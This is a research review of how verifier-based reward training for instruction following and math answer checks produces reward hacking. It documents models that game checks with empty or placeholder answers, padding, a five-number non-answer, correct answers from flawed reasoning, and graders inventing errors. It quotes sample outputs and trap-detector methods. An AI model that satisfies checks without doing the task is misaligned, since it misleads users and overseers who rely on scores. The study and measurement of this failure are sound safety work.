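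The judge's instructions make the problem a little worse. The score is supposed to reflect, among other things, how well the response "conforms to the constraints", but the constraints have been removed from the prompt that the judge sees. If one of them required an emoji after every sentence, the emojis may look like a strange choice by the model.

Yoon and colleagues report a breakdown that helps to test this. They grouped the responses by whether the model passed the verifier before and after training:

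- Where the starting model failed and the trained model passed, quality fell by 2.05 points on average.
- Where both passed, quality fell by 1.26 points.

The objection applies to the first group, in which the model went from breaking a constraint to satisfying it. In the second group, both responses satisfied the same constraint on the same prompt, so any loss of quality from satisfying it would affect both. The starting model had already satisfied the constraint with a better answer, so the decline of 1.26 points in this group was avoidable if the judge's ratings are sound.

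The published averages also allow a rough estimate for the responses that still failed after training. The trained models passed on about 45% of prompts, and those responses account for 0.7 to 0.9 points of the overall 1.55-point drop, however they divide between the two groups above. The other 55% account for the rest, so their quality fell by 1.1 to 1.5 points on average. These figures are approximate because they treat the five configurations as one pool. The failing responses got worse without satisfying the constraint, so their decline is hard to describe as a tradeoff for satisfying it. Some of the decline may still come from honest attempts to comply, since a near miss can be almost as stilted as a success.

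It is less clear how much of the 2.05-point drop was unavoidable. If the avoidable part was the same in both groups, the difference between them, about 0.8 points, would be the quality lost by starting to comply. But prompts on which the starting model already passed tend to have easier constraints. Harder constraints may make a larger drop unavoidable, and they may also lead the model to sacrifice more of the answer than it needs to. The pass-to-pass result cannot separate these two effects.

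Another figure suggests that the unavoidable loss of quality is small. Yoon and colleagues also trained the same models with CALIF, a reward that adds a safeguard for the answer, and quality then fell by only 0.28 points in cases where the model went from failing a constraint to meeting it. So models of this size can learn to meet at least some new constraints with little loss of quality. CALIF models satisfied fewer constraints overall, 34.64% against 44.93%, and may have learned mainly the easy ones. With that caveat, both estimates put the unavoidable part at less than half of the drop.

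Some constraints make a good score impossible. A response that follows one of IFBench's three "copy" constraints perfectly, for instance by repeating the request with one word changed instead of answering it, will look useless to a judge who sees only the request. But these are three of 58 constraints. If the constraints are spread evenly over the prompts, and every one of those responses went from a 10 to a 1, the average would drop by less than half a point. Yoon and colleagues measured a drop of 1.55.

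The benchmarks with lists of criteria avoid the problem differently, by giving credit for meeting the constraints. A model that writes a slightly stilted answer to comply should therefore gain on some criteria. IF-RLVR still lowered the usefulness score in every configuration, by an average of 6 points out of 100.

### Prompts with no added constraint

The objection doesn't apply to prompts with no added constraint, which is why the AlpacaEval 2 result from Pyatkin and colleagues is important. The benchmark's prompts resemble everyday requests, and the trained model's win rate was still 12 percentage points lower than the starting model's. IF-RLVR had changed how the model answers in general, including on prompts where the change served no purpose.

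Mathematics problems are another such test, and they need no judge. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) applied IF-RLVR to two models, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and tested them on problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition. They sampled up to 32 answers to each problem and counted it as solved if at least one answer was right. The share of problems solved fell as IF-RLVR went on, with either 4 or 32 samples per problem.

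Before training, many responses opened with a step-by-step derivation. By the end, most stated an answer straight away. The trained models' most likely first token (a word or part of a word) was usually one that the original models had rarely produced. Its average probability before training was 1.9% for one model and 0.4% for the other. A rare way of answering had become the usual one, much as thin answers took over in the two-strategy example, but here the habit carried over to a different kind of task.

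The model could apparently still solve the problems. When Wei and colleagues controlled how a response opened, the opening affected whether the model could reach a correct answer. This suggests that IF-RLVR mainly changed which approach the model takes first.

In another experiment, the models were trained on mathematics and then on constraints. Their constraint scores rose, but they lost much of their improvement in mathematics. A KL penalty with β = 0.12 preserved most of that improvement but produced the smallest constraint gains of the settings tested.

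Several differences may explain why the Tülu model lost only one point on GSM8K, which seems to conflict with these results. GSM8K problems are much easier, and the Tülu model had already had chat training, unlike the two models that Wei and colleagues used. The standard Tülu test also puts eight worked solutions in the prompt, which may lead a model to work step by step even if it would no longer do so without them. Wei and colleagues ran each training configuration only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Their results best support the claim that a constraint reward can make answers wrong, as well as less pleasing to a judge.

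### Short answers and small models

Judges also tend to prefer long answers. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length, but the 1-to-10 ratings do not, and the judge is explicitly instructed to reward "depth". In at least one case, IF-RLVR made answers much shorter, cutting Qwen3-1.7B's average response on IFBench from 485 tokens to 152. Some of these shorter answers may be better than their scores suggest, since a user who asks a simple question may prefer two good sentences to a page.

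Length preference is unlikely to explain most of the decline. The AlpacaEval score fell despite the correction for length, and Wei and colleagues counted correct answers instead of using a judge's ratings. The judge also doesn't always score longer responses higher. When Yoon and colleagues tried a different bonus on Qwen3-1.7B, responses grew to 1,677 tokens, mostly through repetition, and quality fell to 1.91. But a judge that gives repetitive responses low scores could still score a full paragraph above a good short answer, so the direction of the drop is more certain than its exact size, 1.55 points on a scale of 1 to 10. All the ratings of open-ended answers in these comparisons come from models, and human raters might put the loss higher or lower.

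The models that Yoon and colleagues trained were also small, with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. A more capable model might more easily satisfy a constraint and answer well at the same time. By the reasoning in the previous section's example, this would matter, because a model keeps giving full answers if it can learn to make them pass.

On ComplexBench, the Qwen3 models lost less usefulness with thinking than without it. Qwen3-1.7B fell by 10 points without thinking and by 4 with it, while Qwen3-4B fell by 8 points without thinking and by less than 1 with it. Planning a response may help a model fit the answer around the constraint. But the thinking models also trained with different settings, including a higher learning rate and a longer limit on responses, so thinking may not be the reason. Size alone doesn't account for the pattern, since the 8B Tülu model, the largest of the five,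 lost 9 points. On IFBench, even Qwen3-4B in thinking mode lost quality.

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) extends the evidence to a larger model, which the company T-Tech built from Qwen3-32B to serve more than 200 internal applications in Russian. The team trained on constraints because errors in instruction following and formatting made up 37.9% of the failures in its traffic. It wrote 54 constraints by hand, used language models to expand them to about 43,000, and attached them to 26,000 training examples. When the verifiers alone supplied the reward, the model soon learned to give nearly empty responses that passed the checks. The team then added a penalty for responses that passed the checks but scored below a reference level on a reward model.

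Tsymboi and colleagues ran into this problem while building a product, so their account is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison across several models. But they saw the same failure in a different language, with different constraints, and in a 32-billion-parameter model, four times the size of the largest model Yoon and colleagues trained. That is still small compared with the leading commercial systems, and none of these studies trained one of those.

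## How do trained models satisfy a constraint without doing the task?

Trained models often write the part of a response that the verifier checks and leave out most or all of the rest. Anyone who compares the response with the request can easily see the omission, but the verifier never receives the request.

In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a flower shop sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and would sell 25 more for every yuan it takes off the price. The user asks which price cut gives the highest daily profit. A few lines of algebra give 19.6 yuan, for a profit of 10,404 yuan. The prompt also sets four constraints: at least 972 words, the word "interview" at least five times, four other keywords, and at least six highlighted passages. In the printed output, the trained model repeats the five required words in bold, without writing a sentence or giving a price or profit.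 Each round has six words because "interview" appears twice, so 162 rounds are enough to reach 972.

Yoon and colleagues give shorter examples of this failure. In one, a user asked what a Python function does and added that no word may appear more than five times. Before training, the model explained the function in three sentences, met the constraint and got 7 out of 10 from the judge. After IF-RLVR, its whole response was "config", which also met the constraint but got 1 out of 10. Another user wanted definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The starting model defined all four but forgot the separators. The trained model included the separators and listed the four terms but didn't define any of them.

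A third example uses the emoji constraint from earlier. When asked to explain relativistic speed with an emoji after every sentence, the starting model wrote ten sentences of physics and then the line "Every sentence ends with an emoji." The trained model kept only that line and one sentence of physics.

### Four patterns

*IFDECORATOR* names four patterns in such outputs. The examples below come from the same paper. Most are outputs of a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model trained without any check on whether it did the task.

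| Pattern | What the model writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Copied placeholder | The sample text from the constraint, instead of real content | Asked which basketball team calls Plymouth home, it strings together "[author]", "[team]" and "[city]" and never names the team |
| Dummy list entries | The right number of items with nothing in them | In a dialogue about technology, the second item is "bullet 2 - a concise question" |
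| Trivial repetition | A letter or word repeated until the count is right | "p p p" |
| Copied section markers | The label of a section, without the section | Asked for a question about a game's login process, it writes that Section 1 starts with "Section 1" |

The simplest case is a request for a blog post title in double angle brackets, "like `<<title>>`". A verifier might use a regular expression to match paired brackets, so the model can pass by returning the literal text `<<title>>`.

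In this case the prompt contains a string that passes the check, and the model only has to copy it. Several other published outputs also copy a sample from the prompt. One prompt asks whether a restaurant review is positive or negative and requires two passages in italics, with "*ITALIC TEXT*" as the sample. The response includes the words "ITALIC TEXT" in italics but doesn't say whether the review is positive or negative. A developer could remove this shortcut by leaving samples out of the constraints, but a model could still write an equally uninformative title of its own between the brackets.

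The form of an empty response depends on the constraint. A minimum length, such as 972 words, leads to padding. A rule that covers every word, or a ban on repetition, is easiest to meet with very little text, such as the single word "config". A required marker leads to copying. All of these can appear in one training run. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (*LIFT*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, the set of training constraints released with IFBench. By step 180, they saw high-scoring responses that consisted only of the tokens the constraint required. By step 390, they also saw empty section headers and long repetitions of a single phrase.

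### Trap instructions and the Macro Hack Rate

Researchers choose examples like these by hand, so these examples do not show how common the behaviour is. *IFDECORATOR* measures how often it occurs using trap instructions called "trip wires", which are prompts with constraints likely to elicit one of the known patterns, including the blog title example.

For each trap, the developer writes detectors in advance, which are small programs that each look for a specific exploit, such as the literal text `<<title>>`. Each trap needs its own detectors because the same text can be legitimate elsewhere. For instance, the user who asked about Plymouth wanted placeholders in square brackets, so a detector that flagged every square bracket would be wrong there.

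The model then answers every trap, and the detectors run on its answers. The Macro Hack Rate is the share of traps on which at least one detector fires:

```
MHR(π) = (1/|T|) Σ_{I in T} 1[ d(I, R) is true for some d in D_I ]
```

T is the set of traps, I is one trap, R is the policy's response to I, and D_I is the list of detectors for I. The bracket is 1 if one or more detectors fire and 0 otherwise. If detectors fire on the responses to 20 of 50 traps, the rate is 0.4.

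The detectors' verdicts go into a log, not the reward. If training penalised `<<title>>`, the model could learn to write `<<my title>>` instead, which would pass the verifier but which the detector would miss. The measured rate would then fall while the titles stayed just as empty. Keeping the verdicts out of the reward prevents this, although a developer who uses the rate to choose among many checkpoints brings back a weak form of the same pressure.

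*IFDECORATOR* tracks how often models fall for traps in six training configurations. The rate peaked at 0.6574, or about two traps in three, with script checks as the only reward and no KL penalty. Runs with a KL penalty but no check on the user's intent also had high rates. A model trained without the intent check still scored 90.0% on IFEval, while the best model trained with it scored 87.43%, so anyone choosing between the two by IFEval alone could easily pick the one that gives more empty answers.

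The 0.6574 figure is the highest value from the worst run, measured on prompts designed to tempt the model, so it does not mean that two thirds of the model's ordinary responses were empty.

### Which constraints do the most harm

Yoon and colleagues break down their IFBench results by constraint type, averaging over their five model configurations. Training on verifier rewards raised constraint satisfaction most on word-level constraints, such as using only words whose length is a prime number. Response quality also fell most on these constraints, and the responses became much shorter.

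These are also the constraints that the starting models met least often. Pyatkin and colleagues give pass rates by type for the Tülu 3 8B model, which both studies trained:

| Constraint type in IFBench | Before IF-RLVR | After IF-RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 45.3% | 53.1% |
| Format | 35.2% | 64.3% |
| Sentence | 13.3% | 36.7% |
| Words | 7.0% | 48.1% |

A low pass rate gives the few passing responses a lot of influence. Suppose a training prompt has one constraint and the model meets it 7% of the time. Then 56% of GRPO's groups of eight contain no pass at all, and the model learns nothing from them. About three quarters of the remaining groups contain exactly one pass, which gets an advantage of +2.65 whatever it says. (Real training prompts often have several constraints and give credit for each, so the signal is less all-or-nothing than this.)

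The only response that passes is likely to be short, for the same reason as with the emojis. The effect is stronger here because seven of IFBench's thirteen word-level constraints apply to every word, and a response has many more words than sentences. If a model gets 97% of words right, a five-word answer passes 86% of the time and a hundred-word answer about 5%. Many count constraints favor longer answers instead. A rule requiring a minimum number of pronouns or different words is easier to meet in a longer answer, so it creates less incentive to cut the explanation.

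Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because sentence constraints started from a much lower pass rate than format constraints, yet the model improved less on them. Word-level rules are also the hardest to combine with good writing, as in Pyatkin and colleagues' example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. With only four categories, we can't separate the effect of rare passes from that of awkward rules. Yoon and colleagues found that CALIF, their reward with a safeguard for the answer, kept quality near its starting level on every type without shortening the responses. This suggests that at least some of the brevity was avoidable, although models trained with CALIF also met fewer constraints overall.

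### Shorter responses

Response length is the easiest symptom to track. When Goldstein and colleagues trained a model on IFTrain, its median response to held-out prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180, when the reward had reached its maximum of 1, and to 18 words by step 390. At step 180, the model's IFBench score had risen from 27% to 43%, but its scores on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, which also grade substance, had fallen by one or two points.

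Goldstein and colleagues trained the same model on prompts of a similar form, with a reward that also checked for required content, and its responses did not collapse. The prompts came from different topics, so the comparison isn't perfect, but this result makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning shortens answers whatever the reward is.

Tsymboi and colleagues also saw length drop sharply in their Russian-language system, where one response to a question contained only the initials the constraint required. Training with DPO on the same data had earlier made responses about one and a half times longer without improving constraint satisfaction. A change in length can therefore come from the training method as well as from the constraints.

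A short answer can still do the task. *SciIF* (2026), a benchmark for following instructions in scientific problems, compares Qwen3-8B before and after reinforcement learning with verifiers. The trained model did better on IFEval's length limits, often by stopping early and compressing its content while, in the paper's interpretation, still doing the task. Chat models tend to add pleasantries and elaboration to their answers, and users lose little when these are cut. In the paper's main evaluation, the share of correct answers rose slightly, from 24.3% to 25.7%, as the pass rate on single constraints rose from 5.0% to 11.7%. A falling median length is a good reason to read the responses, but it doesn't show whether they still do the task.

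### Answers that look normal

Pattern detectors work on responses that are visibly broken. The flower-shop output would set off any reasonable repetition detector. The trained model's answer on relativistic speed would probably set off none of the four kinds. It has no placeholder, dummy list or section marker, and its one sentence of physics is fluent and roughly correct. The judge still gave it 2 out of 10, because it contains almost no useful information. Detectors also can't recognise a confident falsehood or a shortcut that nobody has described yet. So a low Macro Hack Rate means only that the model avoids the known patterns on the traps.

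For a broader measure, Wei and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from outside the training loop, sort responses to constraint prompts into three classes. "Contentful" responses followed the instructions with real substance. "Shortcut" responses passed the verifiers with brief text, stock openings or placeholders. The rest failed the verifiers or had severe defects. Shortcuts rose from 4.5% of responses before IF-RLVR to 40.1% at the end. In a separate audit of responses that passed the verifiers at the end of training, 73.5% were shortcuts.

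These shares come from ordinary training-style prompts, so they are better evidence of how common the behaviour is than the trap results are. They may be somewhat too high, since the definition of a shortcut includes brief text and a judge could count a good short answer as one. But this bias would have to be very large to account for a ninefold rise.

To detect shallow answers, a judge needs to see the request and consider how much of it the response fulfils. The 1-to-10 ratings measure this, and "config" and the list of musical terms received the lowest possible score. A judge can also compare two responses side by side. Yoon and colleagues used this method to compare two trained models, showing the judge each pair in both orders and counting a win only if it preferred the same response both times. Comparing responses from before and after training in the same way would show whether an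 answer had become shallower, even if it still read well by itself.

A more specific method is to write down what the answer must contain. In *LIFT*, the model drafts a document from an outline, and each constrained section can have rules about form as well as content requirements, such as discussing the historical significance of the painting *Dogs Playing Poker*. A judge model checks one requirement at a time against only the relevant passage, so an empty section with perfect formatting fails its content requirements.

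The judge is still much too lenient. Goldstein and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on 305 items. It accepted 221 of the 227 responses that people considered valid, but also 45 of the 78 that they rejected. When it had to search the whole document for the relevant passage, it accepted 68 of the 78. Content requirements can catch a missing answer, but a judge this lenient will let many weak answers through.

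Some requests can be checked without a judge. The flower-shop question has a numerical answer, so a program could look for 19.6 and 10,404 in the response as well as count its keywords. Adding constraints to problems with known answers would give developers an easy way to check whether responses still solve the problem, though it wouldn't cover requests for an explanation or a recipe.

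## Do released models show the same pattern?

Among released models, too, those that satisfy more of IFBench's constraints tend to give worse answers to the requests. The cause is harder to establish, because developers train these models on many tasks at once and don't always publish the rewards. The most informative case is OLMo 3, an open model family with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning.

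### Frontier models on IFBench

Yoon and colleagues ran a set of current frontier models on IFBench. They measured constraint satisfaction with the benchmark's own programs, using the loose version of the scoring. For response quality, they averaged ratings from three judge models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), which scored how well each response answered the request from 1 to 10. Models with higher constraint satisfaction tended to have lower response quality. The paper links this pattern to models trained with reinforcement learning for instruction following, such as DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

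To test whether the models that satisfy the most constraints are worse at answering questions in general, Yoon and colleagues also gave the models the requests alone. Every model in this comparison answered well without the constraints. Adding them lowered quality, and the largest drops were among the models that satisfied the most constraints.

That still doesn't show that they take shortcuts, because the judges don't see the constraints and may mark down an honest attempt to meet one. Suppose two models write equally well, and each gets a 9 when it ignores a constraint and a 6 when it satisfies one without a shortcut. If the first satisfies half the constraints and the second satisfies 80%, they average 7.5 and 6.6. The second model has a lower quality score and a larger drop from 9, although neither takes shortcuts. Awkward constraints alone could therefore produce both findings.

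A fairer comparison would use only the prompts on which both models pass. The two models in this example would then tie at 6. Yoon and colleagues made a similar comparison for the models they trained themselves, and quality still fell by 1.26 points, but they don't report one for the frontier models. One would expect much the same frontier results whether reward hacking were common or rare. There seems to be no published replication or reply yet, which is unsurprising for a preprint from October 2026.

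### An answer made of five numbers

Comparing individual responses can settle, for one prompt, what the averages leave unclear. Given a request by itself, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a substantive explanation, which the three judges scored 9.33 on average. Yoon and colleagues then added a requirement to include exactly five numbers, and the model's entire response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The verifier found five numbers and gave it full credit, while the judges scored it 2.00 on average.

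Nearly all of the 7.33-point drop was avoidable. The constraint applied only to numbers, so the model could have kept its first explanation and added or removed numbers until there were five.

As with the emoji rule, a very short response is a safer way to pass, because every date, quantity and numbered heading in an explanation counts towards the five. But the example doesn't show that a reward taught DeepSeek V4 Pro to do this, since misunderstanding an unusual instruction could also lead a model to give a strange response.

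One example also doesn't show how often this happens. DeepSeek's own tests suggest that the model usually follows instructions and writes well. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports side-by-side comparisons with a Gemini model on writing tasks. On fiction, DeepSeek's model won 61% of the comparisons on instruction following and 81% on writing quality. DeepSeek V4 Pro won 23 of 49 comparisons with Claude Opus 4.5 on more complex instructions. DeepSeek was evaluating its own product, but these results still count against the idea that the model abandons the task whenever a prompt contains an instruction about form. The failure may be mostly limited to the artificial constraints that IFBench uses.

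### OLMo 3 before and after reinforcement learning

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which also developed *Tülu 3* and IFBench, trained both the Think and Instruct versions of OLMo 3 with supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning (DPO), then reinforcement learning (RLVR) (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of checkpoints, each consisting of a model after DPO and its counterpart after RLVR. In all three pairs, the RLVR checkpoint satisfied more of IFBench's constraints but gave lower-quality answers.

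The OLMo 3 pairs are better evidence than the comparison across companies. DeepSeek V4 and a Claude model differ in size, training data, fine-tuning and much else, and any of these could affect both scores. The two checkpoints in an OLMo 3 pair share nearly all of this, so something in the reinforcement learning probably lowered the quality.

But that stage also included tasks other than checkable constraints, and the comparison can't separate their effects. For instance, rewards for correct final answers might also make a model's explanations shorter. To isolate the effect of the constraint reward, Ai2 would have to train again from the same DPO checkpoint on the same tasks without the constraint prompts. The experiments described earlier come closer to isolating it, since most of them used the verifiers' scores as the only reward. The three pairs also belong to one model family and share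 a recipe, so they should count for less than three independent results.

The objection about awkward constraints also applies to another measurement by Yoon and colleagues, the probability that the DPO checkpoint assigns to each response when given only the request. This probability fell after RLVR, so the new responses were less like what the earlier model would have written in answer to the request. But a model that hasn't been shown a strange constraint would also assign a low probability to an honest attempt at meeting it, so the fall is weak evidence about the cause.

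OLMo 3 and *Tülu 3*, where a mixture of constraint prompts and mathematics left the chat score intact, may differ because of how they were tested. AlpacaEval 2, the chat test for *Tülu 3*, uses ordinary requests, while the OLMo 3 comparison rates answers to requests with constraints attached. A model could keep its score on the first test and still get worse on the second. This may be true of the frontier models, which answer well until someone adds a constraint.

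Hamish Ivison co-authored *Tülu 3*, the IFBench paper, *Olmo 3* and the study by Yoon and colleagues. This overlap between Ai2 and its critics makes it less likely that the OLMo 3 result reflects a misunderstanding of the training, but it also means that much of the evidence on this question comes from connected groups.

### What the developers rewarded

A high IFBench score does not establish that the developer trained only on constraint checks, as the available training reports show.

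NVIDIA gives the most detail. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the company describes how it trained a 550-billion-parameter model in three main steps:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on example responses.
2. A single stage of RLVR that covered instruction following together with mathematics, code, chat, safety, search and many other tasks.
3. Distillation from more than ten specialised "teacher" models. The main model writes a response, and the relevant teacher supplies a training signal for each token.

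One of the teachers specialised in instruction following and factuality. Programs checked some of its instruction-following tasks and LLM judges checked others. The team also rewarded it for declining to answer when it was unsure, and mixed in training on human preferences, to avoid "behavioral collapse" and preserve the quality and helpfulness of its responses.

Nemotron 3 Ultra's IFBench score was 62.3 after fine-tuning, 78.4 after the RLVR stage and 81.7 at the end. Most of the gain came in the RLVR stage, before the specialised teacher was involved, when constraint prompts were one task among many. So the model was not trained with IF-RLVR alone, and NVIDIA took specific steps to protect quality. If Yoon and colleagues are right that it still satisfies constraints well but produces low-quality responses, either those steps were too weak or much of the low quality comes from genuine attempts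 to meet awkward constraints. Quality ratings for the IFBench responses would help to decide between these explanations, but NVIDIA's stage-by-stage results do not include them.

Less is known about the others. Yoon and colleagues state that OLMo 3's reinforcement learning included checkable constraints "alongside other tasks". They cite DeepSeek V4 as a model trained with reinforcement learning for instruction following but do not describe its rewards. DeepSeek V4's IFBench score doesn't show what those rewards were, because a model can also learn to satisfy constraints from good examples or from a judge that grades the whole response.

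Another NVIDIA model, described in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), offers more direct support for a causal link. The developers put instruction-following reinforcement learning first among the training stages. One of their two reasons was that it "can negatively impact human alignment capabilities", meaning scores on tests such as ArenaHard that measure which answers people would prefer. A later stage with a reward model could then repair the damage, and they found that this later stage had a negligible effect on instruction-following scores. The model scored 83.13% on IFBench. Their remark explains a design choice and is not a controlled result, but they had a practical reason to get it right and made it months before Yoon and colleagues published.

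Its predecessor, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), is connected even more closely to the experiments, because NVIDIA trained it on some of the prompts that researchers use to study the problem. The training data included the IF-RLVR prompts that Pyatkin and colleagues released, 40,000 filtered synthetic prompts, and 60,000 prompts that paired real users' messages with constraints from IFEval's categories. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a later switch from separate training stages to training on all tasks simultaneously, whereas *Nemotron-Cascade 2* kept the stages and changed their order.

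Some recipes report gains on broader tests as well. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, included a 90-step instruction-following stage in which rubrics, or lists of criteria, specified what a response had to contain. IFBench rose by 14 points to 77.8, and AdvancedIF, whose expert-written criteria also cover substance, rose by 17.4 points to 62.9. When Yoon and colleagues trained the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B on constraint checks alone, its IFBench score also rose, but the share of AdvancedIF responses that met every criterion fell from 18.1% to 12.4%. Responses became shorter in both cases. *Rufus-Air* attributes its model's shorter responses to the model learning to leave out padding, because padding sometimes breaks a constraint, and the AdvancedIF gain makes that explanation plausible. A released model can apparently go through a successful instruction-following stage without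 the collapse seen in the experiments, at least when the reward takes content into account.

### IFBench in public rankings

A buyer or developer who relies on published scores would have trouble noticing any of this. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, added IFBench to its Intelligence Index in 2025. The index combines several benchmarks into one widely quoted score. In a post from May 2026, Ai2 explained the choice and listed some results, which show how far the IFBench ranking can depart from the overall one:

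| Model, May 2026 | IFBench | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.1% | 57 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 75.9% | 60 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 73.9% | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.3–58.6% (range for three Claude models) | 57 |

Claude Opus 4.7 failed more of the constraints than the other three models. This doesn't establish that it is much worse at following instructions, because the score doesn't measure whether a model answered the requests properly. Claude Opus 4.7 may have answered more of them properly than the others did, or it may have been worse at both answering requests and meeting constraints. Likewise, a high score is no evidence that a model gives empty answers.

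Yoon and colleagues write that Artificial Analysis assesses instruction following using only these constraint scores, but the scores no longer count towards its headline index. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from the index on June 16, 2026 "due to saturation", meaning that the benchmark no longer separated the best models well enough. Five weeks earlier, Ai2's post had presented IFBench as not yet saturated. As of late November, IFBench was not among the index's nine components.

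Artificial Analysis still runs IFBench on new models, as an additional evaluation with 294 questions and five attempts at each. It still uses "rule-driven assessment", so the response "No. 0 1 2 3 4," would earn full marks for its prompt. In November, Grok 4.3 ranked first on the company's public *IFBench Benchmark* page with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each.

Developers' technical reports have a similar gap. Yoon and colleagues note that several of them use IFBench's constraint scores alone to measure instruction following. Most developers also publish results on chat or preference benchmarks, but these could easily miss a decline in quality that appears when a constraint is added. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 on the request without the constraint, so a chat benchmark of ordinary requests would have recorded an excellent answer, and IFBench would have recorded a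 satisfied constraint. The model could do well on both tests without ever having to satisfy a constraint and answer well in the same response.

Artificial Analysis could add the missing measurement with fairly little extra work. It already has the IFBench responses, and it uses panels of model judges for several of its other evaluations. It could have a panel rate how well the same responses answer their requests, and publish that score next to the constraint score.

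## What goes unscored when the check is a matched answer or a passed test?

A check that matches the final answer doesn't score the reasoning, the model's confidence or the readability of the response, and a software test misses much of what determines whether anyone would keep the code. The resulting failures are subtler than the empty answers that constraint training produced, because repeating the word "interview" won't produce the right price for the flower shop. Some of these failures don't matter to a user who only wants the answer.

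### From a response to a verdict

An answer check first has to find the answer in the response and then compare it with a key. Developers usually ask the model to put its final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame around it. The book *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints a simple checker of this kind, which comes down to two lines:

```
def reward(response, key):
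    boxes = re.findall(r"\\boxed\{([^{}]+)\}", response)
    return 1.0 if boxes and boxes[-1].strip() == key.strip() else 0.0
```

The first line collects the contents of every box. The second compares the contents of the last box with the key, character by character, after removing any spaces at the ends. If there is no box, the full version looks for text after "final answer" or "answer".

Suppose the question is how much a flower shop should take off its price, and the correct answer is 19.6. A check that only matches the final answer gives a score of 1 to a correct derivation ending in `\boxed{19.6}`, to the box by itself, and to a page of false algebra ending in the same box.

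This checker can also give a correct answer 0, because its pattern does not allow braces inside the box and so misses a fraction written as `\frac{1}{2}`. A better parser fixes that. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used exact matching for short factual answers but a library called math-verify for mathematics. Better matching still leaves the text before the box unscored. The book's own attempt to score that text adds 0.2 if the response contains "Step" or "Therefore", which rewards text that looks like a derivation.

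### Right answers from bad derivations

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a correct answer is an unreliable sign of correct reasoning, because a model can reach it through flawed logic or a lucky error. They add that models trained on final answers often write invalid proofs and often accept invalid proofs as correct. They give these problems as their reason for building a different kind of reward, but don't quantify them.

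In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Four annotators then studied solutions that reached the right answer by unsound reasoning and sorted the flaws into six types.

| Flaw | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
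| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares a rule true for all n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the correct x = 1003 after some confused steps, with no justification | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that gives the largest area | 18 |
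| Irrelevant error | Finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these flaws are more serious than others. Someone who forgets to check that x isn't zero has mostly solved the problem, but someone who cancels the sixes is using a method that will fail on nearly every other fraction.

Miracle steps are the oddest type. One problem asks for all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. The model tries two pairs that don't work, then writes down the correct pair without deriving it. It checks the case n = 1 and claims that this pair is the only solution.

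To find out where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of the problems with other flaws. The researchers think the model had probably memorised some of these answers before reinforcement learning. Allowing 64 answers makes the test lenient, and they accept that the link to memorisation is only a correlation. But the checker gives a recalled answer the same credit as a derived one.

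Counting only final answers can therefore make a model look much better at mathematics than it is. With 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the trained model got the right answer at least once on about 58% of problems. The figure was 27% when the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also had to accept the reasoning. With that many attempts, a model has many chances to reach the right answer by luck through flawed reasoning, so the gap would be smaller with one attempt per problem.

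Stronger models also reached right answers through unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly only through unsound reasoning, and gave them to four leading models of 2025. The reasoning was unsound in 4 of 29 right answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. The researchers chose questions that had already produced unsound reasoning, so the rates on ordinary problems are probably lower.

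It is less clear that the reward causes the bad reasoning. Mang and colleagues trained the same base model again with a reward model that grades the whole derivation against a list of criteria for each problem. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Small errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because longer derivations leave more room for slips. Mang and colleagues don't report how often miracle steps occurred before either kind of training, so the answer reward may have made them more common or only failed to remove them.

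The second model also got more right answers. Sound reasoning and correct answers seem to support each other here, which can happen in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory when work on one task makes the other easier.

Shao and colleagues found a related problem when they trained a model to grade proofs. The model wrote an analysis of each proof and gave it 0, 0.5 or 1, and its reward depended on how close that grade was to an expert's. It could therefore earn full reward by giving the right grade and inventing errors to justify it. So they trained a second model to check whether the reported errors existed, and included its verdict in the reward. The average quality of the analyses, as rated by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades stayed as accurate as before, so comparing grades alone could not have detected the improvement.

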